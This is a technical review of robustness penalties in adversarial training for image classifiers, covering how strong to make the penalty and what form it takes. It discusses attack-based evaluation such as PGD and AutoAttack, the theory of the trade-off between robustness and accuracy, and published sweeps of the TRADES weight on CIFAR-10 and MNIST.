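# Robustness penalties in training: how strong to make them and what form to give them

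## What is a robustness penalty, and what does its weight multiply?

A robustness penalty is a term that developers add to a machine-learning model's training loss so that small changes to an input have less effect on the output. The idea comes from image classification. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel a copy in which someone has changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, choosing the changes to mislead the network. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Ordinary training does little to prevent these errors, so developers who want a more stable model have to add a penalty to the loss. They then have to decide how much weight to give the penalty and what it should measure.

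The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), where an image network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The paper's explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. An image has many thousands of input values, so these small shifts can add up to a large change in the score.

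### Measuring robustness

Researchers define a "small" change by fixing a radius ε and a norm, the rule for measuring distance. The attacker may use any valid input within ε of the original. Under the maximum norm (written ℓ∞), ε limits the change to each input value separately. The usual setting on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, so each colour value may shift by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) instead limits the combined size of all the shifts, so a radius of 0.5 in that norm allows a different set of attacks.

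Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the radius. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unmodified input is also within the radius. Researchers cannot test every point within the radius of an image, so they run a particular attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack is weak, the measured robust accuracy is too high.

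The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the original input or a random point near it, PGD computes the input gradient, which gives the direction in which each input value would have to move to raise the loss. It moves every value a small step that way, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. Under the maximum norm one step is

x_next = project( x_now + s · sign(input gradient) ),

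with s as the step size. A single step of length ε from the original gives the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients alone would not do much better.

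PGD still has settings that an evaluator can choose badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximize different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases. Adversarially trained models had smaller drops. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The model trained with TRADES, the method introduced in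 *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it remains in common use, for instance in the experiments of *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

Gradient masking caused many of the large drops. A model exhibits gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but its gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found the problem in seven of nine defences from a single conference. Scale alone can cause it. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits (its raw class scores, before they become probabilities) by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, the gradient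 of the loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined for this effect kept 79.67% accuracy under a version of PGD that climbs the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under the whole of AutoAttack. Warning signs include one-step attacks that succeed more often than iterative ones, attacks without gradient access that succeed more often than attacks with it, and a larger radius that brings no more successes.

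AutoAttack can miss masking as well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 61.8% with AutoAttack and about 11% with an attack they adapted to its design. They used only 100 test images, but a gap of fifty points is far too large to be sampling noise. A robustness penalty can also produce masking if training reduces the penalty in a way that hinders the attack without making the model more robust.

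### The general objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which we can write together as θ, to make a loss small on average over the training examples. With a robustness penalty the quantity to minimise is the average of

L(x, y) + β · R(x, y).

Here x is an input and y is its correct label. L is the standard loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. R is the robustness penalty, a number that grows when small changes to x alter the model's output or loss. L and R both depend on θ. The penalty weight β is zero or positive, and when β = 0 the objective is L alone, as in ordinary training.

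The weight β multiplies only the penalty R, and the radius ε is used in computing R. Many methods compute R by running PGD within ε of the input x to find an attacked input x′, then comparing x′ with x. The radius limits how far that search can go, and β determines how heavily its result counts against the standard loss. A developer can raise either one without changing the other.

### Converting between α, λ and β

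Papers write this objective in several notations, and the same number can mean different things in each. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs,

α · L(x) + (1 − α) · L(x′),

with x′ produced by FGSM. They used α = 0.5 in every experiment and reported that this first guess had worked well enough for them not to explore others. Dividing the whole expression by α leaves its minimum where it was and gives

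L(x) + [(1 − α)/α] · L(x′).

The penalty is now the attacked loss, its weight is β = (1 − α)/α, and α = 0.5 becomes β = 1.

The attacked loss is a slightly odd measure of sensitivity, though, because it stays high for a model that gives the same wrong answer to x and to x′. Such a model is inaccurate but perfectly stable. Rearranging the mixture without any division isolates the part that comes from the attack:

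L(x) + (1 − α) · [L(x′) − L(x)].

With the difference in loss as the penalty, the weight is 1 − α, so the same α = 0.5 gives β = 0.5. Plain adversarial training minimises only the attacked loss, which is this form at β = 1. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference form and lists β = 0 as standard training, 1/2 as the even mixture and 1 as PGD training. Readers therefore have to check which penalty a paper uses, because β = 1 means full adversarial training when the penalty is the difference and an even mixture when it is the attacked loss. A weight of b on the attacked loss corresponds to a weight of b/(1 + b) on the difference, so no finite b gives full adversarial training.

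In the difference form, β also has a natural upper limit of 1. The total coefficient on the clean loss is 1 − β, which is negative when β exceeds 1, so raising the clean loss would then lower the objective for a given attacked loss. Penalties that compare the model's two predictions without using the label contain no L(x) term and have no such limit.

TRADES uses a penalty of that kind, and Zhang and colleagues write its weight as 1/λ, so a small λ means a strong penalty. In their main comparisons they set 1/λ to 1 or 6. Their theoretical objective for two classes puts λ inside the penalty function, where it divides the product of the two scores, so 1/λ does not multiply the penalty. For example, with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), a product of zero gives a penalty of 1 for any λ, while putting λ outside the function would give 1/λ. Only the version with λ outside the function, which they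 use for training with several classes, translates directly into β.

The same paper describes an earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, whose objective uses both α and λ. Its α multiplies the attacked loss, whereas the α in the FGSM mixture multiplies the clean loss. The distance between the clean and attacked logits is multiplied by 1/λ. In this report's notation, the method has two penalties, the difference in loss with weight α and the difference in logits with weight 1/λ.

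| Objective as published | Penalty R | Weight β | β at the published setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of clean and attacked loss (Goodfellow and colleagues) | attacked loss | (1 − α)/α | 1 |
| The same mixture, rearranged | attacked loss minus clean loss | 1 − α | 0.5 |
| Attacked loss alone (Mądry and colleagues) | attacked loss minus clean loss | 1 | 1 |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | difference in predictions | 1/λ | 1 or 6 |

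### Why β has no universal scale

Converting the weights to one notation does not make them comparable, because the effect of a given β depends on the units of the penalty. Suppose R is the squared size of the input gradient. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 does not change the images, but it divides the gradient by 255 and its square by 65,025. The developer would have to multiply β by 65,025 to get the same training. Changing the norm, or averaging over classes instead of summing, also changes the penalty's scale. A larger radius increases the penalty even if β stays the same, because the attack finds larger differences.

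For a linear classifier, the sum of the absolute weights is how far the score can move per unit of radius in the maximum norm, so penalising that sum looks much like adversarial training. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with a radius of ε = 0.25. When they instead penalised the absolute weights of the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was already too strong, and the network stuck at more than 5% error on its own training data. They explained the difference for the linear case. Adversarial training puts the sum of weights inside the loss, where its effect fades once the model classifies an example with confidence, whereas the separate penalty still applies however confident the model is.

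A second difficulty is that raising β usually lengthens the training step as well as shifting the balance between L and R. Each step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the total gradient, which is the gradient of L plus β times the gradient of R. If the two gradients have the same length and direction, going from β = 0 to β = 6 makes the step seven times as long, as a higher learning rate would. Most training runs also apply weight decay, a constant pull of all parameters towards zero, and the same decay coefficient is then only a seventh as strong relative to the total gradient. The effect is smaller when the two gradients point in different directions, but it rarely disappears. The division by α above also rescales the gradient. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), someone who rewrites the even mixture as β = 1 must therefore halve the learning rate and double the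 weight-decay coefficient to reproduce the original run.

Weight decay matters enough here to distort comparisons. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), raising the decay coefficient in TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased clean accuracy by about one point and accuracy under AutoAttack by about four. That experiment did not vary β, so it does not show how much of any published β effect is due to weight decay, but it suggests that a study which sweeps β with everything else fixed is varying more than one thing.

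How serious this is depends on the optimiser and the architecture. Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves its updates unchanged, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes, following Adam's inventors. Many image networks also contain normalisation layers that make the output independent of the overall scale of the weights. In these networks, the effective learning rate also depends on the size of the weights, and is often the learning rate divided by their squared norm, as *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) explains. Weight decay then moves the weights towards a size that compensates for a larger loss. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) finds that when the loss is multiplied by c, SGD with weight decay needs at most log c divided by the product of the learning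 rate and the decay coefficient in extra steps.

With typical values, that bound can exceed the length of a training run. For c = 7, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0002, it is about 97,000 steps, while 100 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 39,000. The compensation may be faster than the bound, but it isn't guaranteed to finish within the run.

### The main families of penalty

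Most proposals for R fall into four families. Penalties on a difference in predictions, such as TRADES, run an attack on each training input and measure how far the model's output moves. Gradient penalties usually don't use an attack and instead measure the size of the input gradient, the rate at which the loss begins to change as the input moves. Curvature penalties measure how quickly that gradient changes, because a loss that is flat at x can still rise steeply a short distance away. Penalties based on a worst-case bound compute an upper limit on the loss anywhere within the radius, and training lowers that limit. This can yield a proof of robustness, whereas a failed attack shows only that the attack found no counterexample.

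## Why should a larger weight cost clean accuracy?

A classifier can fail on an attacked input in two ways. It may already get the unmodified input wrong, or it may get that input right and then change its answer somewhere within the radius. Zhang and colleagues gave each case a name, working with two classes. Their model computes a score f(x) and answers +1 or −1 according to its sign, so its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. No input belongs to both groups, and together they contain every input on which an attack can succeed, so

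robust error = natural error + boundary error.

A developer who cares more about one kind of error than the other can weight the sum and look for the model that minimises

natural error + β · boundary error.

At β = 1 this is the robust error itself. For models that minimise the sum exactly, a larger β can never lower the natural error. Suppose the best model at a weight β₁ has natural error N₁ and boundary error B₁, and the best model at a larger weight β₂ has N₂ and B₂. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

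N₁ + β₁B₁ ≤ N₂ + β₁B₂ and N₂ + β₂B₂ ≤ N₁ + β₂B₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≤ 0, so B₂ cannot exceed B₁. The left-hand inequality then gives N₁ ≤ N₂. Both errors may also stay the same. If some model has no natural error and no boundary error, it is the best choice at every β, and the penalty does not lower clean accuracy. Whether a larger weight lowers clean accuracy therefore depends on whether such a model exists and whether training can find it.

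### From error rates to a trainable loss

Networks cannot train on error rates directly. A tiny change to the parameters usually leaves every answer as it was, so the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues replace the counts with a surrogate loss φ, a function such as the hinge loss that falls as its argument grows and is at least 1 when the argument is zero or negative. They prove that

robust error − lowest possible natural error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate loss) + average of max φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ),

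where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x. The first term on the right covers the natural error. The excess surrogate loss is the amount by which the average of φ(f(x) · y) exceeds its minimum, and the function ψ⁻¹, which depends on the choice of φ, converts that amount into an error rate. The other term covers the boundary error. If the decision boundary passes within ε of x, some x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign. The product f(x) · f(x′) is then zero or negative, and φ is at least 1, so every boundary error adds at least 1 to the total before averaging. TRADES takes its penalty from this term.

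The bound holds for every data distribution and every positive λ. For common surrogate losses it is also as tight as a general bound can be, because for any level of robust error there is a distribution, a model and a λ that bring the two sides arbitrarily close. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on MNIST with networks trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3, and the two sides differed by less than 0.007 at each of four values of λ.

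The bound holds for every λ, so it gives a reason to train on an accuracy term plus a stability term but no reason to prefer a particular weight. The conversion ψ⁻¹ from excess loss to excess error changes nothing for the hinge loss, but for the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, an excess loss of 0.02 is compatible with an excess error of about 0.17. Zhang and colleagues leave ψ⁻¹ out of the training objective for simplicity and rely on λ, which also sets the trade-off, to make up for the omission. The weight in a trained loss is therefore a different quantity from the β that multiplies an error rate, and the thresholds in the next two examples are not recommended settings.

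### Two examples of the switch

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the input is a single value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line is divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate. The Bayes classifier, which gives the most probable label at every point, makes no natural errors. But every point lies within ε of the edge of its stripe, so an attacker can always succeed and the boundary error is 1. A constant classifier that answers +1 everywhere is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0. The weighted sum is 0 + β for the Bayes classifier and 0.5 + 0 for the constant one. The Bayes classifier therefore has the lower sum when β is below 0.5, and the constant classifier has the lower sum when β is above it.

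The example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) is closer to how image classifiers seem to work. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One stable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η · y, where η can be as small as 3/√d. With d = 10,000, that minimum is 0.03, and a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03 · y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

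An attacker with a radius of 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from η · y to −η · y. The average of these features then has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The stable feature is either 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

If the weak features are 99% accurate on clean inputs and 1% accurate under attack, their natural error is 0.01, their robust error is 0.99, and the difference of 0.98 is boundary error. The stable feature has a natural error of 0.05 and no boundary error. The two are equally good when 0.01 + 0.98β = 0.05, which gives β ≈ 0.04. The switch comes at a much smaller β than with the stripes because the stable feature lowers clean accuracy by only four points, while the constant classifier lowered it by fifty.

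| Example | Accurate but fragile model | Stable model | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0 + β | 0.5 + 0 | β = 0.5 |
| One stable feature, many weak ones | 0.01 + 0.98β | 0.05 + 0 | β ≈ 0.04 |

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier, however it combines the stable and weak features. With these numbers, a classifier whose clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, and 96% caps it at 76%. In 5% of inputs the stable feature is wrong while the weak features are usually right, so a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak features when the two disagree. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak features, and following them there gives the wrong answer.

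Under this limit, a classifier with natural error δ has a boundary error of at least 1 − 20δ, so its weighted sum is at least δ + β(1 − 20δ). When β is above 0.05, that expression falls as δ rises, until δ reaches the stable feature's error of 0.05. At these weights, no classifier has a lower weighted sum than the stable feature.

### Are real classes too close together?

In both examples, the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy comes from the data distribution. In the stripe example, a permitted change can move a point into a stripe with a different correct label, so a model that never changes its answer within the radius must be wrong on about half the inputs. In the other example, the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues stress that this conflict remains even with unlimited training data.

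Photographs may not be like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label, under the maximum norm, in four image datasets. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual radius of 0.031. The smallest in any of the four datasets was 0.094, on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. The smallest distances from test images to training images with a different label were slightly larger.

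If every pair of points from different classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to radius r. Yang and colleagues construct one that measures an input's distance to each class and picks the nearest. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change of size r can raise the distance to its own class to at most r and lower the distance to any other class to no less than r, so the classifier's answer stays the same. For such data, a larger β should not reduce clean accuracy.

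The proof requires the full classes to be separated, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that closer pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. That is weak evidence in high dimensions. Among tens of thousands of samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which has 10,000 weak features, any two will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, compared with a radius of 0.06. Such a dataset would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new samples from the same distribution. The measurements therefore show that a robust classifier could fit the images at hand, but not whether one could do so for unseen images.

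Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider two classes that may overlap and allow the model to be any division of the input space, however complex. They assume that the Bayes classifier is unique and that one class becomes more probable than the other at a steady rate with distance from its boundary. They compare this classifier with the one that minimises robust error. Within any bounded region, the sets of inputs that the two classifiers assign to the positive class lie within a distance C·√ε of each other if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and within C·ε if it is smooth. Both labels are almost equally likely near the boundary, so shifting it slightly reduces clean accuracy only a little.

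So for a fixed distribution, the conflict fades as the radius shrinks. The stripes don't contradict this, because their width is tied to ε and a smaller radius means a different distribution. The theorem doesn't settle the matter for images at 8/255, since C depends on the distribution and nobody knows its value there. It also keeps β at 1 and varies only the radius. Morris and colleagues prove a version for finite training sets, but the proof requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as ε to the power −1.5d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, ε to that power has more than 6,900 digits at the usual radius.

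### Too few training examples

Even if an accurate and robust model exists, the training set may be too small to identify it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can produce a trade-off where the true relationship has none. Its simplest case is a linear model with three inputs. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, c), and the only training example has a nonzero value in the third input alone. Many coefficient vectors fit that example, and the usual rule of taking the smallest gives (0, 0, c). If a correctly labelled example with inputs (1, 1, 0) is added, the smallest vector that fits both examples is (½, ½, c).

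The first coefficient's error has fallen from 1 to ½, but the second coefficient, which was exactly right, is now off by ½. If the inputs vary independently around zero with variances V₁ and V₂, the average squared prediction error changes from V₁ to (V₁ + V₂)/4. The extra example therefore makes the model worse whenever V₂ is more than three times V₁. Attacked copies of training images act as extra examples like this one. Their labels are right, but fitting them can disturb a simple rule that already worked well on most inputs. The problem disappears once there are enough examples to determine every coefficient.

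Extra training data does not have to come with labels. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled images, and then trains a robust model on all the data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model has no more clean error than the ordinary one, and that its robust error equals its clean error. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images and attacked the models with 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255.

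| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, with the unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with the unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Without the extra images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points relative to the standard model trained on the same images. The shortage of data therefore accounts for a good part of the loss, but this experiment does not show whether more images would remove the rest. The loss also depends on the kind of attack. When the attacker could rotate and shift the image, robust training raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without unlabelled data.

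Experiments appear to conflict on how the amount of training data changes adversarial training's effect on clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the clean-accuracy gap shrank as labelled examples were added. These findings may both be right, because the gap may first grow with the amount of data and then close. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, concurrent work by Min and colleagues proved this pattern for small perturbations in a simple model. Min and colleagues tested it only in simulations.

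Even if the classes are well separated, learning a robust classifier still takes data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) explains that many lines may divide two separated groups of points without error, but only one is fully robust if the radius is as large as the separation allows. Finding that line takes examples close to the edges of the groups, and such examples may be rare. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise to new inputs, and stresses the amount of training data.

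### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs a task that some classifier can solve robustly and accurately, but no linear classifier can. Each of n inputs is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. The sign of the inputs' sum predicts the label very accurately when n is large. But the sum averages only 0.02n in the right direction, and an attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can move it by 0.5n. Rounding each input back to +1 or −1 before summing undoes the attack without losing accuracy.

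The set-up looks much like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with many weak signals and an attacker who can overwhelm their sum. The difference is that their weak features vary continuously, so a shifted value looks like any other value and rounding cannot restore it. In Nakkiran's task the trade-off holds only among simple models. For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, he proves that

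robust error + (natural error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ, so the robust error approaches 1 as the natural error approaches 0. In another of his constructions, one fragile input gives the label away, while the remaining inputs determine it only through a computation that takes exponential time. An ordinary classifier can read off the fragile input, but a robust one has to do the computation.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited capacity explains the loss of clean accuracy in deep networks, which are large enough to memorise random labels. Nakkiran's paper anticipates a reply, that gradient descent may find networks that are too simple even when the architecture could represent a robust one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) supports this with synthetic data in which some features separate the classes into five alternating bands and other, more complex features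 separate them into seven. At small perturbation radii, adversarially trained networks became robust using the five-band features alone. At larger radii, full robustness required both kinds of feature, and adversarial training produced classifiers with 50% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs, no better than guessing. More recently, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than fitting the data would require.

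### A penalty on harmless changes

The surrogate loss can create a conflict of its own. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a clean input and 0.70 on the attacked copy. With two classes, both answers are right, so this input adds nothing to the natural error or the boundary error. A penalty on the difference between the predictions is still positive. The KL divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is about 0.20 here. If the model gave 0.70 on both inputs, the penalty would be zero and the standard loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.36. When β is above about 1.5, the less confident model has the lower total loss, even though both models classify the input correctly. Lower confidence does no harm on this input, but the same parameters also classify harder ones, where a smaller margin can lead to a wrong answer. The argument that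 the KL penalty smooths predictions too much starts from this effect.

When the objective is written in error rates, the weighted sum at β = 1 is the robust error, so no larger weight could reduce that error any further. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless measured higher robust accuracy at β = 6 than at β = 1, which shows that minimizing the surrogate loss differs from minimizing the error rates.

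### What each explanation predicts for β

Under all four explanations, clean accuracy can fall as β rises, but the explanations differ on where it falls and what would prevent it.

| Cause of the conflict | Effect of raising β | What should reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution | clean accuracy on new inputs falls, even with unlimited data and any model | a smaller radius |
| Too little data | clean accuracy falls on new inputs but can stay high on the training set | more labelled or unlabelled examples |
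| Limited capacity | clean accuracy falls on the training set as well | a larger or differently built model |
| The surrogate loss | confidence falls even where no answer would change, and accuracy can follow | a different penalty |

Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in networks trained with adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to help it generalise, narrowed the gap and improved test accuracy for TRADES and robust self-training. These results suggest a shortage of data rather than limited capacity. They do not rule out a conflict in the distribution, because a large network could memorise widely spaced training points from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues and still fail on new ones. A better test would hold the model, the penalty, β and the radius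 fixed and keep adding data. The loss of clean accuracy should shrink towards zero if the shortage of data is the only cause, and level off above zero if anything else contributes.

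## What happens to accuracy and robustness as the weight is raised?

In the 2019 paper that introduced TRADES, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, at ten values of β and measured its clean and robust accuracy each time. They trained it for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, and measured robust accuracy by attacking the test images with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows eight of the ten settings. Its last column is the rise in robust accuracy since the previous row divided by the fall in clean accuracy.

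| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, robust accuracy rose 18.15 points and clean accuracy fell 4.30, a gain of 4.2 points for each point lost. Between 1 and 5, robust accuracy rose 5.96 points and clean accuracy fell 5.29, a gain of 1.1 for each point lost. Single rows are less reliable than these totals, because repeated runs at one setting differed by a few tenths of a point, about the size of the last gain (0.39 points).

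The gains shrink because raising β reduces the boundary error but increases the natural error, and robust accuracy depends on both. The boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, as far as the attack can find it. From β = 4 to β = 5, the boundary error fell by 1.57 points and the natural error rose by 1.18, so robust accuracy rose by 0.39. Robust accuracy peaks where the two changes cancel, which is beyond the largest β in this sweep.

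On MNIST, raising the weight over the same range barely reduced clean accuracy. With a small network and a radius of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% at β = 0.1 to 95.65% at β = 5, while clean accuracy fell from 99.41% to 99.16%, a difference of 25 images out of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task is easier. The small radius was not the only reason for the small drop, since a larger network that they trained at β = 6 and a radius of 0.3 still had 99.48% clean accuracy.

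The TRADES paper reports that the method is fairly insensitive to the weight β, and afterwards uses only β = 1 and β = 6, on a much wider network. Raising β from 1 to 6 on that network increased robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%. Robust accuracy rose 2.0 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, a better ratio than the ResNet-18 achieved between β = 1 and β = 5.

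The choice of attack can reverse the apparent effect of β. Zhang and colleagues also tested the wide network with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the image that changes the network's answer. As they configured it, the attack rarely succeeded, and accuracy under it fell from 84.03% at β = 1 to 81.24% at β = 6. When an attack fails on almost every image, accuracy under attack mostly follows clean accuracy, so a developer who tuned β with this attack would have picked too small a weight.

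### Wider networks peak at larger weights

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Wu, Chen and colleagues extended the sweep to β = 21 and repeated it at three network widths. Their networks had 34 layers, and the width multiplies the number of channels in each layer. They trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and tested with 20-step PGD at 8/255, using a larger step size than Zhang and colleagues because they found this made the attack more effective. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, averaged over three runs.

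| β | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26% / 47.81% | 84.44% / 54.45% | 84.90% / 54.18% |
| 9 | 73.78% / 48.01% | 82.77% / 55.34% | 84.13% / 55.29% |
| 12 | 72.29% / 47.87% | 81.59% / 55.61% | 83.59% / 55.98% |
| 15 | 70.98% / 47.15% | 80.69% / 55.49% | 82.81% / 55.96% |
| 18 | 70.13% / 47.02% | 79.97% / 55.43% | 82.21% / 56.43% |
| 21 | 68.95% / 46.26% | 79.25% / 55.31% | 81.74% / 56.07% |

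Robust accuracy was highest at β = 9 for width 1, at 12 for width 5 and at 18 for width 10. The exact peaks are uncertain. At width 5, for example, every weight from 9 to 21 came within 0.3 points of the best. It is clearer that β = 6, which Zhang and colleagues had carried over to a wide network, was close to the peak for the narrow network and too low for the wide one. At width 10, raising β from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy by 2.25 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.69. At width 1, raising it from 6 to 9 increased robust accuracy by only 0.20 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.48.

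Too large a weight can reduce both clean and robust accuracy. In the narrow network, clean accuracy fell by 4.83 points and robust accuracy by 1.75 between β = 9 and β = 21. Over the same range, Wu and colleagues found that perturbation stability rose from 71.92% to 75.17%. Perturbation stability is the share of inputs on which the attack does not change the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The penalty was therefore still making the model's answers more stable, but more of the stable answers were wrong.

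At a fixed β, widening the network had the opposite effect. With β = 6, going from width 1 to width 10 raised clean accuracy by 8.64 points and lowered stability by 2.08. Wu and colleagues explain the lower stability through the local Lipschitz constant K, the largest rate at which the loss can change as the input moves within the radius. The attack moves the input by at most ε, so

attacked loss − clean loss ≤ ε · K.

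They prove that the input gradient, and with it K, grows no faster than the square root of width times depth. The proof covers fully connected networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values, and it gives only an upper limit on K, which wider networks may not reach. They also tested the effect of width more directly by recording the largest input gradient along each training attack, which was generally larger in wider networks.

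Results under other attacks justify a smaller increase in β on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues retested the width-10 models with FAB and Square Attack, two components of AutoAttack, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack in a much stronger configuration than the one from 2019. Between β = 6 and β = 18, robust accuracy in this retest rose by 2.06 points under PGD, but by 0.55 under Carlini–Wagner, 1.38 under FAB and 0.40 under Square Attack. At width 5, it rose by 0.71 points under PGD and fell by about half a point under Carlini–Wagner and Square Attack. Part of the gain measured with PGD was therefore specific to that attack.

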